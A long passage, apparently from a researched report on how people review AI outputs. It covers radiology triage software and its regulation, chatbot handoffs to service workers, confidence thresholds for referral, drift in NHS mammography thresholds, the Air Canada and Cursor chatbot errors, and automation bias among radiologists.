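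The median reporting time per X-ray also fell, from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays the software classed as "normal". If the software misses the only abnormality on an X-ray, it puts the image in this category, where the radiologist spends the least time. Because reporting was faster, even low-priority X-rays were finished sooner after the start of a session than before, despite being further down the list. All eight radiologists read the X-rays first without the software and then with it, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity.

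When an AI drafts a report in full sentences and misses a finding, the draft can falsely state that the finding is absent, as happened with some of the collapsed lungs at Northwestern Medicine. The radiologist then has to notice the problem and also delete the reassuring sentence.

### Which errors a person still sees

In all six arrangements, a radiologist looks at every scan. The arrangements differ in how many people look, when they look, and whether anything draws their attention to the error.

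| Arrangement | Cancer or bleed the model missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered worklist | The usual readers see the scan, but later | The usual readers see the scan early and can clear it |
| Marks during reading | The usual readers see the scan without a mark on the disease | The usual readers see the mark and can dismiss it |
| Alert after a normal reading | The usual readers see the scan, but no alert prompts a second look | The radiologist sees the alert only after calling the scan normal |
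| AI as one of two readers | One radiologist sees the scan, and others see it only if the first is suspicious | One radiologist reads the scan, and another person settles any disagreement |
| Score decides the number of readers | One radiologist sees the scan if the score is low | Two radiologists see the scan if the score is high |
| Drafted report | The radiologist sees the scan beside a draft that omits or denies the finding | The radiologist sees the finding in the draft and can delete it |

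### What regulators assume about the reader

The FDA classifies this software by the information it gives the radiologist. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists four types, all in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Before selling a class II product, a company usually has to show the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

**Triage software** changes the order in which radiologists read scans. The regulation covering it, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires the company to summarise tests of how accurate the algorithm is and how well it prioritises scans, such as how much sooner clinicians open them. This type of software depends on radiologists reading the unflagged scans as carefully as before.

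**Detection software** marks parts of an image for the radiologist to examine. According to the regulation reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Medical image analyzer*, it is not meant to replace a radiologist's review, sort scans by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. The radiologist still has to search the rest of the image and work out what each mark means.

**Diagnosis software** describes how suspicious a lesion looks. The current US regulation, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR), leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinical user. The company must show that the software improves readers' performance. It must also test the software alone, so the results should allow aided readers to be compared with the software alone as well as with unaided readers.

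The fourth type combines detection and diagnosis.

The European Union has no equivalent categories. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies diagnostic software mainly by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. The software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious decline in health or to surgery, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Vara's software, which combines tags and alerts, has the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the EU.

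In the US, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies with an earlier clearance skip this review for some new products in all four categories. The FDA refused in April 2026, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Harrison.ai had argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily detect software changes that affected safety because they look at the images themselves. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition may not be known until after the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. The dispute was about product changes, but the FDA's reasoning applies equally to everyday errors, since a radiologist can examine an image carefully and still lack the information to tell that the model is wrong.

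## How a chatbot passes a conversation to a person

A radiologist looks at every scan in the arrangements described above, but a chatbot can finish a conversation without any employee reading it. How a company connects its chatbot to its staff therefore determines the reach rate, the share of errors that a person sees.

### Four ways to involve a service worker

In the simplest arrangement, the bot answers every customer first and transfers a conversation to a service worker only when something signals that the bot has failed. If the bot gives a wrong answer and no signal follows, nobody at the company finds out.

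A company can have service workers watch an AI agent's chats live, as Taobao does, and take over when one goes badly, without waiting for the customer to ask for help. But a worker with several chats open can't read every message, so they may miss an error that is on the screen.

An AI agent can also ask the worker a question without handing over the chat. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) calls this a "whisper". CHAP is a draft technical standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording work that people and AI agents share. The agent might ask, for example, whether to refund or replace an item. If nobody answers by a deadline, a default applies. The worker deals only with the question the agent asks, so a whisper doesn't address errors elsewhere in the conversation.

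If the AI only drafts replies, staff can stop an error before it reaches the customer. A worker edits, sends or discards each draft. This takes staff time because the worker has to review every draft, including the correct ones. The worker may also approve a bad draft. Shahid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which the founder of a small software company approves AI-drafted replies to customers. One reply misstates the refund policy, and the customer later disputes the payment. The founder then checks the records and finds seven other customer requests involving the same wrong policy.

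Companies can also check a sample of conversations after they end. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,508 conversations that a financial platform's customer service chatbot handled after its launch. They rated 89.5% as correct, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 conversations handled by an older system. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, so differences in their questions may explain some of the gap.

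The review found fault with about 158 of the new system's conversations. The main advantage of checking finished conversations is that it can find errors customers never complained about. But by then the customer already has the wrong answer, and the company has to contact them again to correct it. Staff who check a random 2% of conversations will also see only about 2% of the errors.

A company can change arrangements as it gains experience with an agent. Shahid and colleagues propose starting in "shadow" mode, where the software records the agent's output without delivering it. They then propose a trial in which a person reviews everything, followed by normal operation, in which the company decides what still needs review.

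### What triggers a transfer

When a bot answers customers first, it needs a rule for bringing in a service worker. The most obvious trigger is the customer asking for a person, either by typing the request or pressing a button. But these requests don't show whether the bot was wrong, because some customers ask before it has answered anything, and customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to ask.

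Companies can also bar the bot from deciding cases that involve certain topics or sums of money. In another example from Shahid and colleagues, an AI agent proposes a customer credit above a set limit, so the case goes to a reviewer. The reviewer changes the amount to one that exceeds a second limit, so the case goes to another reviewer before the software can issue the credit. Such limits don't detect errors, because they send both right and wrong proposals to a person. A limit on payments can stop a large payment that the bot shouldn't make, but it has no effect when the bot wrongly refuses to pay.

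Low confidence is the only common trigger meant to detect a wrong answer before the customer reacts. The software scores each reply, for instance by how well the question matches an article in the company's help pages. In a sample policy from Shahid and colleagues, a score below 0.70 leads to a full review, and a score from 0.70 up to 0.85 leads to a spot check. Replies with higher scores go out with occasional sampling at most. A person reviews all high-risk cases, whatever the score.

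This trigger fails when the bot is wrong but the score is high, which can happen if the question closely resembles the wrong article. Wu and colleagues describe a customer who could not find an asset after moving it between accounts. Their system chose a help article that was too specific for the problem. A retrained version asked the customer for more information instead.

A chatbot's repeated failure to resolve a request is a less direct sign that its answer is wrong. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a rule that a chatbot should transfer customers who raise the same unresolved request at least three times, even if the wording changes. A message that adds a new question or detail doesn't count. Applying the rule requires comparing the meaning of each message with earlier ones, and a small OpenAI model asked to check whether chatbots followed it was right in only 56% of test conversations.

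A customer who keeps asking may have received a wrong answer, or a correct one they don't like. For example, someone might ask three times for a refund that company policy rules out. Either way, the customer has already had two unhelpful replies by the time the rule applies.

Software can also look for signs of anger, such as insults or messages in capital letters, but this check can miss a wrong answer that pleases the customer. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, wrongly gave Jake Moffatt good news about his fare, so a check for anger would not have flagged the conversation.

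### Fixed rules for transfers

Wu and colleagues' system splits the decision to transfer a conversation between a language model and ordinary code. When a message arrives, the language model identifies its subject, rewrites it as a search query and flags whether the customer may need a person. If the code can't settle the matter at this point, the software searches the help articles and checks the customer's account details against the company's rules. The language model then uses the results to choose whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or transfer the conversation.

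The model can propose a transfer, but fixed rules in the code determine whether it goes ahead. The code tracks how many clarifying questions the bot has asked and whether the customer has requested a person. The company sets the thresholds, so a single message containing a word such as "human" may not be enough to trigger a transfer.

Fixed rules make transfers more predictable, because the same proposal in the same state always has the same result. They also stop the bot from asking clarifying questions indefinitely. The software logs each step, so staff can work out why a transfer did or did not happen.

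But the rules depend on what the code records. If the bot gives one confident wrong answer and the customer accepts it, the code has nothing to count. The code also resets its record when the subject changes, to keep information about one problem from affecting another. A customer who asks for a person about a blocked withdrawal and then mentions a tax report might have to ask again.

### A refund request from first message to transfer

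Suppose a customer buys a coffee machine for $240 and it arrives cracked. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days and damage claims for 60. Its bot can pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. The code allows a transfer to a person if the bot proposes a larger refund or the customer has made the same request three times.

On day 40, the customer writes that the machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The bot finds the order, matches the message to the article on ordinary returns and replies that the deadline has passed. The reply is wrong, but the match has a high score and the customer has been polite. The $100 limit doesn't apply because the bot isn't offering money.

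In this set-up, the bot's wrong answer doesn't get a human check. If the bot had found the right article, it would have proposed a $240 refund, and the case would have gone immediately to a service worker because the refund was over the limit.

The customer repeats the request, now angrily. The language model proposes a transfer because of the tone, but the code blocks the transfer because it has counted only two requests. The bot explains the 30-day deadline again. When the customer asks a third time, the code allows the transfer. A customer who gave up after the first or second reply would have lost the refund without any employee seeing the case.

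### What the service worker needs to see

The transfer helps only if the service worker can tell what went wrong. Wu and colleagues' system shows the worker the customer's latest question, the relevant parts of the conversation and the bot's attempted answer. It also lists up to 50 help articles the software found and any company rules that matched the customer's account.

In the coffee machine example, the worker could spot the article on damaged goods in the list and see that the bot had used the wrong article. A worker who saw only a refund request on day 40 might check the ordinary deadline and repeat the bot's mistaken refusal.

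An early test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the list of articles would often contain the right one. The language model chose the wrong article for about 58 of 309 customer questions. The search left the right article out of its top 50 for only about 10 of the 309, so the list contained the right article for at least 48 or so of the model's mistakes. The worker would still have to find it among as many as 49 others.

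The worker also needs to know what the bot told the customer. Otherwise the customer has to explain everything again, and may leave out the statement that needs correcting. For example, the Air Canada representative Moffatt phoned could correct the chatbot's answer only if Moffatt mentioned it or the airline's system displayed it.

A transcript shows what the bot wrote but not whether it was right. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, support staff leave a note for the next shift, warning that an AI draft quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it. Without the note, the next worker would have to discover the error again.

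Transfers can also help the company improve the bot. In Wu and colleagues' system, service workers mark the article that would have solved the customer's problem, and the company can use these labels to train the software that ranks articles. But the labels come only from transferred conversations, so they leave out wrong answers that customers accepted.

### Why containment can mislead

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a service worker. Companies have a reason to track it, since each contained conversation saves staff time. But the rate counts customers who gave up or left with a wrong answer along with those whose problem the bot solved.

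The table gives an invented example of a company that makes the button for reaching a person harder to find but doesn't change the bot. The example assumes that 60% of customers with an unsolved problem contact the company again within a week, and that none of the customers whose problem the bot solved do.

| Of 1,000 conversations | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred to a service worker | 300 | 150 |
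| Solved by the bot | 600 | 600 |
| Ended without a solution or a transfer | 100 | 250 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 85% |
| Bot's customers who return within a week | 60 | 150 |

The containment rate rises by 15 points, although the bot solves no more problems than before. All the extra contained conversations come from customers who would have reached a service worker if the button had been easier to find.

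The change shows up in repeat contact, which is when a customer returns about the same issue within a set period. The number of returning customers rises from 60 to 150. Repeat contact is the better measure because a customer may discover after the conversation that the answer didn't work.

Counting the customers who return still misses many failures. In the example, the number of customers who have an unsolved problem but don't come back rises from 40 in the first case to 100 in the second. Some customers go to a competitor, as the Cursor users who cancelled their subscriptions may have done. Others discover the error too late to be counted. Moffatt emailed Air Canada about the chatbot's answer only after about twelve weeks, so a count of customers who return within a week or a month would have missed him.

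Counting repeat contacts can also overstate the number of failures. A customer may return to ask when a correctly approved refund will arrive, and the software may treat this as the same issue. Moffatt's phone call on the day he used the chatbot could have counted as a repeat contact, although he asked a different question about the same fare. The company also has to recognise the customer across channels, since someone who gives up on a chatbot may phone instead.

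### Rights to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bans companies from using automated systems as their only form of customer service. A bot must let the customer ask for a person at any point, including the start. A person must then respond in real time, and companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average.

A customer who is unhappy with the service worker can ask to be transferred to a supervisor or a quality department. If the company can't make the transfer within three minutes, it may contact the customer later the same working day. It must not cut the customer off because the wait is too long.

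The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as energy, water, passenger transport and post. It also covers banking and telecommunications, although those industries' own rules take priority. It covers other businesses that sell to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million.

Under this law, a company could hardly use a rule like the one in the coffee machine example to block an explicit request for a person, but it could still use such a rule for transfers the customer hasn't asked for. The law also requires companies to give customers a reference number for complaints and for questions that need further action, or have another way to identify the customer and the issue. This should make repeat contacts easier to recognise, even when the customer changes channels.

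The law took effect on 28 December 2025. Its transitional provision gives companies 12 months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six, according to the Spanish law firm Monlex. Kiwa's business guide, *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, also gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline.

The European Union has no equivalent right that applies across industries. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that companies can't make a chatbot their only contact channel, but consumers using one have no general right to demand a person. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, is a regulation, so it would apply directly in all 27 member states. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the act would give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service.

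The proposed right may start later in the conversation than the Spanish one. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describes it as an option for existing customers who can't find a solution to their problem. If the final text keeps that condition, companies and customers could disagree about when a chatbot has failed. The wording could still change. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

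## How cases are chosen for review, and the errors this misses

Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so an organisation has to pick cases for review by some sign that an error is likely, usually a confidence score.

### Scores and calibration

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right, and the organisation sends any output that scores below a threshold to a reviewer. The score may come from how closely a question matches a help article, from the model's own calculations, or from prompting a language model to rate its confidence.

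A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If a chatbot is calibrated, 90% of the replies it scores at 90% are right. If only 80% of them are right, it is overconfident. To check calibration, staff need outputs with known answers, which they group by score before counting the correct ones in each group.

Many scores, including those for matching help articles, are not probabilities. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the article their search software ranked first was the right one only about 57% of the time.

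A confidence score helps reviewers choose which outputs to check only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and scores every reply at 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give reviewers no way to choose between replies.

### When a case is worth reviewing

Let p be the probability that the model's output is wrong, L the cost of an uncorrected error and k the cost of a review. As before, c is the catch rate and s the spoil rate. A review corrects an error with probability pc, so it saves pcL on average. It costs k, plus an average of (1 − p)sL for the correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. Sending the case to a person is worthwhile if:

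pcL > k + (1 − p)sL

Solving for p gives the referral threshold:

p > (k + sL) / (L(c + s))

Suppose an error costs $40, a review costs $1 and reviewers introduce errors into 2% of correct outputs. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the company should send them every case with an error probability above 4.9%. That threshold rises to 8.7% if they catch only 50% of errors, and to 37.5% if they catch only 10%. The company should send fewer cases to weaker reviewers because each review costs the same but is less likely to correct an error.

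Even if reviews were free (k = 0), reviewing every case would not be justified. The threshold would be s/(c + s), or 3.8% for reviewers who catch half of the errors. Below that level, reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected. The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A screening programme would need separate weights for a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler rule for a reviewer who is always right. The model should escalate a case when its probability of error exceeds the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. With the same costs of $1 per review and $40 per error, the threshold is 2.5%. If a company used this threshold with reviewers who catch half of the errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs, it would lose money on average by reviewing cases with an error probability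 between 2.5% and 8.7%. At 5%, for example, a review saves $1.00 on average and costs $1.76, including the cost of spoiled outputs.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that expected costs rise as a model's estimates become more biased. Suppose replies that score 95% are right only 88% of the time. The company sends them without review because their apparent error rate of 5% is below the 8.7% threshold. Since their true error rate is 12%, reviewing them would have saved about 70 cents per reply after the cost of review.

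### How language models decide when to ask

A language model that can act for itself has to choose whether to act or ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using records of real decisions. The main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

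In most runs, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple rule was for that type of case, so they could compare the models' caution at the same stated accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its cases when the stated accuracy was around 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still escalated half at 91%. According to the fitted trend, two other models would escalate most cases even at 100%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its caution.

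The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). Averages hid some of the largest errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low on a group of loans to 27 points too high on a group of Wikipedia comments.

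Prompting helped somewhat. Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and letting it reason longer, raised its share of cost-minimising choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. The same changes raised the share from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba.

Fine-tuning worked better. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. But the calculation started from the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The training therefore taught the model to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate one, and nobody supplies that figure when a chatbot gets a new question.

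The experiment also treated the recorded human decision as the right answer, which by definition gives the reviewer a catch rate of 100% and a spoil rate of zero. The experiment therefore can't show which cases would benefit from review by someone who can make mistakes.

### Learning to defer

Confidence-based selection estimates only how reliable the model is. Learning to defer also estimates how reliable the person would be on the same case, so c and s vary from case to case.

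Selection by confidence would treat two customer questions alike if the chatbot had a 15% chance of being wrong on each, even if service workers were much better at catching errors on one of them. For example, they might catch 80% of errors on a question about damaged goods but only 10% on one about foreign tax. With the earlier costs and spoil rate, reviewing either answer costs $1.68 on average. The review saves an average of $4.80 on the damaged-goods question and $0.60 on the tax question, so only the first should go to an ordinary service worker.

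Computer scientists developed the idea in papers including Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In 2023, Google researchers applied it to medical images with a system called CoDoC. CoDoC learned from past cases that included a diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. It found the range of scores in which clinicians had been more reliable than the model, and passed new cases in that range to clinicians.

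The method needs records of what people decided on cases where the truth is known. Radiology has some, although the truth can take years to learn. A support department may have very few, because most customers never say whether an answer was right. The estimates can also go out of date when the organisation replaces the model or its staff.

Some later systems do not model the person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju draw on this research, but their rule is based only on the model's accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), Google's mammography software is always the second of two readers, and human readers settle disagreements.

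In their simulation on past examinations from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), the radiologist and the software together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that two human readers had found. Most of the cancers in both groups were of higher-risk types. A system that could predict when a second person would do better than the software might find some of the 40 missed cancers, while a fixed role treats every examination the same way.

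### Errors with high scores

Errors with high confidence scores go unreviewed even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies. Its confidence score is 98% for 9,000 of them, which include 180 errors, and 70% for the other 1,000, which include 300 errors. If the company refers replies with more than an 8.7% chance of error, reviewers see only those 1,000. The reach rate is 62.5% (300 of 480 errors), and no reviewer sees the other 180.

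Reviewing the remaining 9,000 replies would cost $9,000. Reviewers who catch half of the 180 errors would correct 90, saving $3,600, but they would also make about 176 correct replies wrong, costing roughly $7,000. The company would lose less money by leaving the errors uncorrected, unless it can find another way to identify them.

Confident errors do more damage when the confidence score is wrong. A company may change a policy without updating the articles its chatbot uses, or a hospital may buy a scanner whose images look different from those the software was trained on. The model can then make the same mistake on every case of that kind, each with a high score. Moving the threshold won't separate these errors from correct outputs. Staff have to find them in other ways, such as checking a random sample of high-scoring outputs, following up complaints or waiting to see which patients fall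 ill. In breast screening, an error of this kind is a cancer on a mammogram that the software has tagged "normal".

### A threshold that no longer fitted

A Google-led study by Kelly and colleagues shows how a shift in the data can stop a threshold from working as intended. The team first ran the software on past screening examinations of 115,973 women at five NHS services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the team counted cancers found up to 39 months later, including those found at the next screening. When the team counted only cancers found at the original screening, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%.

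The team then connected the software to two of the services, covering 12 sites in London, between November 2023 and February 2024. The software analysed new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set the threshold for each service using images from around 2016. Within about two weeks, they saw that the software was marking far more women for recall than the human readers, and they raised the threshold.

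| Women marked for recall | Software | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The software was meant to mark at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. The new threshold achieved this at the first service, but at the second the gap was still more than five points.

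The software still ranked mammograms as well as before. Given one breast with cancer and one without, it gave the one with cancer the higher score about 98% of the time, on both old and new images. But its scores had risen overall, so with the old threshold it marked too many women for recall. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. The services had newer X-ray machines, and in the older data the software marked 10.9% of women for recall on one newer machine model, against 6.3% on its predecessor. The mix of cases also differed, and the human readers had become more selective.

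This error was fairly easy to spot because it created too many alarms. If the scores had drifted downwards, the software would have marked too few women, and some of the missed cancers might have been found only years later. The team couldn't measure missed cancers during the test, so it watched the recall rate instead. A recall rate can show that the software is behaving differently, but not whether it is marking the right women. Monitoring was even harder because the numbers were small. The two services found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women during the test, and the rates varied considerably from week to week.

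Too many alarms would also have created work for the people who settle disagreements. In the simulation on past examinations, using the software as the second reader cut initial human readings by 46% but raised readings to settle disagreements by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Too low a threshold would add even more of these extra readings.

### Tests of transfer decisions

Researchers at the British bank NatWest tested an AI agent for customers reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. The agent asks questions, classifies the case and directs the customer to a specialist team (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Helping Customers in Distress*). A separate model checks for signs that the chat should end, such as the customer being vulnerable or wanting to stop, and offers another route, such as a phone line to specialist staff.

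The team tested the agent on about 3,000 synthetic cases. Language models played the customers, using transcripts of real phone calls and details from past cases. With the best underlying model, the agent's classifications were 30.6% more accurate than those of the bank's older phone menu system. The gain was 16.0% when the bank's experts played the customers.

The agent made more than 90% of the transfers it should have made, and more than 90% of the transfers it made were appropriate. But the team measured this with a set of trigger phrases. A frightened customer may not use any of them, and the paper gives no results from real customers.

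The team also asked GPT-4.1 to rate the conversations. Its yes-or-no ratings of empathy and frustration matched people's ratings only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases, but the bank would first need a reliable way to find them.

*AI Escalation Management* describes another test, which Qiscus, a customer service software company, ran on real conversations. Three members of its customer service team labelled 4,265 messages from 100 conversations according to whether a person should take over at that point. The company compared a single AI agent that makes every decision with a system that splits the work among several specialised agents. It ran each design with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

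Qiscus' *5 Best LLMs for Customer Support, Based on Our Own Research* gives further scores for the same experiment. The table combines both accounts, and its two approximate figures are calculated from the company's other scores.

| System | Messages needing a person that it flagged | Other messages that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 8% |
| One agent, GPT-4.1 | 64% | 23% |
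| Several agents, GPT-4.1 | about 82% | 45% |
| Several agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 87% | 54% |

Each system in the table flagged more of the messages that needed a person than the one above it, but also more of those that didn't. Splitting the work among several agents therefore had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for transferring a customer, and did not clearly make the software better at identifying which customers needed a person.

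The percentages are weak evidence of how often chatbots fail in general. The staff marked 85% of the messages as needing a person, which would be a very high share for a chatbot meant to answer routine questions. The scores also imply about nine messages that needed a person for every one that didn't, while the full dataset has between five and six, so the scores probably come from only part of the data. Because the test counts individual messages, a bot that transfers a customer after several exchanges scores poorly even though the customer reaches a person.

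NatWest's test compared transfers with trigger phrases, and Qiscus' test compared them with staff opinions about who should handle the conversation. Neither measured the reach rate, so a bot could score perfectly on either test and still give a confident wrong answer to a calm customer with a routine question.

### Air Canada and Cursor

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling on Air Canada contains no sign that an employee checked the chatbot's answer before Jake Moffatt relied on it. Both sides agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket the same day for $794.98 and, still relying on the answer, bought a return ticket five days later for $845.38. If staff had checked finished chats the next day, they might have prevented the second purchase but not the first.

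It is impossible to tell from the ruling whether the answer had a confidence score, but comparing the answer with the web page it linked to would have exposed the error, since the page contradicted it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page, which would have left the review to the customer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

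Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November 2022, six days after the chatbot's answer. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot's wording was misleading and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

It is less clear what staff saw at Cursor. Fortune reports that there was no human behind the email from "Sam" about the invented login policy. Cofounder Michael Truell blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" in a Reddit post quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He also said the company used "AI-assisted responses as the first filter for email support". Mathew Patterson, writing for the customer service software company Help Scout, points out that this doesn't make clear whether a person was involved. Still, the email probably went out without an employee reading it.

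The bug that Truell was investigating may have come from a change in how Cursor secured login sessions. If so, the bot was answering questions about a fault that its documents may not have covered. Conditions would have changed since the bot was set up, much as they did for Google's software with the newer X-ray machines.

Cursor's users exposed the error by discussing it publicly. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, the company corrected the answer on Reddit three hours after the original post. Moffatt, who was dealing with Air Canada alone, waited about twelve weeks for a similar admission. Patterson asks how many customers a company might turn away with wrong information before one is "noisy enough or popular enough" for staff to hear.

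Truell said that Cursor now labels AI replies to support emails. The label may make customers more careful about relying on them.

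## Automation bias among radiologists, and the rejection of correct alerts

In radiology, the first condition for human review usually holds, because a radiologist looks at every scan. The radiologist still has to notice the model's error and overrule it. The model's output can interfere with both by influencing where radiologists look and how they judge what they see. Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting the model's correct findings.

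### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias can occur when the software marks nothing, as well as when it marks something. Suppose the software leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist calls the mammogram normal. This is automation bias only if the radiologist would have found the cancer without the software, or did notice something suspicious but dismissed it because there was no mark. If the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway, it is an ordinary misreading. Researchers can rarely tell from a single missed cancer which of these happened, so they compare many readings made with and without the software.

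Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. For example, a radiologist is complacent if they skim a mammogram that the software left unmarked because the phone is ringing. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer may have looked too briefly, taken the missing mark as evidence that there was no cancer, or both.

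Trusting the software can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint shadow has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the software doesn't mark it. The software misses 10% of cancers and leaves 80% of harmless areas unmarked. If its error rates don't depend on how faint the shadow is, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.1/0.8, which cuts the chance from 20% to about 3%. Dropping the suspicion may then be sensible, although it would mean missing about three cancers in every 100 such cases. But if the software is more likely to miss faint cancers, the missing mark is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, and a radiologist who still treats it as strong evidence gives the software too much weight.

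People may also defer to advice that doesn't come from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate however it was labeled.

### Following a wrong suggestion

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 participants to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was real, suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

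| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The middle column implies a spoil rate of 18% to 20%, because the radiologists gave the wrong category on about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions. They rejected some of the system's suggestions but had trouble telling the good ones from the bad. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the 40 mammograms right and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for accepting every suggestion.

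Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% with right suggestions to 20% with wrong ones, but this overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions because it includes the benefit of right ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score. If, for example, these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

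In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI. The experts repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. They did better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%.

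Counting complete reversals leaves out smaller shifts. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI. Researchers call this ratio the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

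Doctors who read an image correctly may still follow bad advice from an AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. When the AI's risk estimate was misleading, residents who had chosen the right BI-RADS category still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

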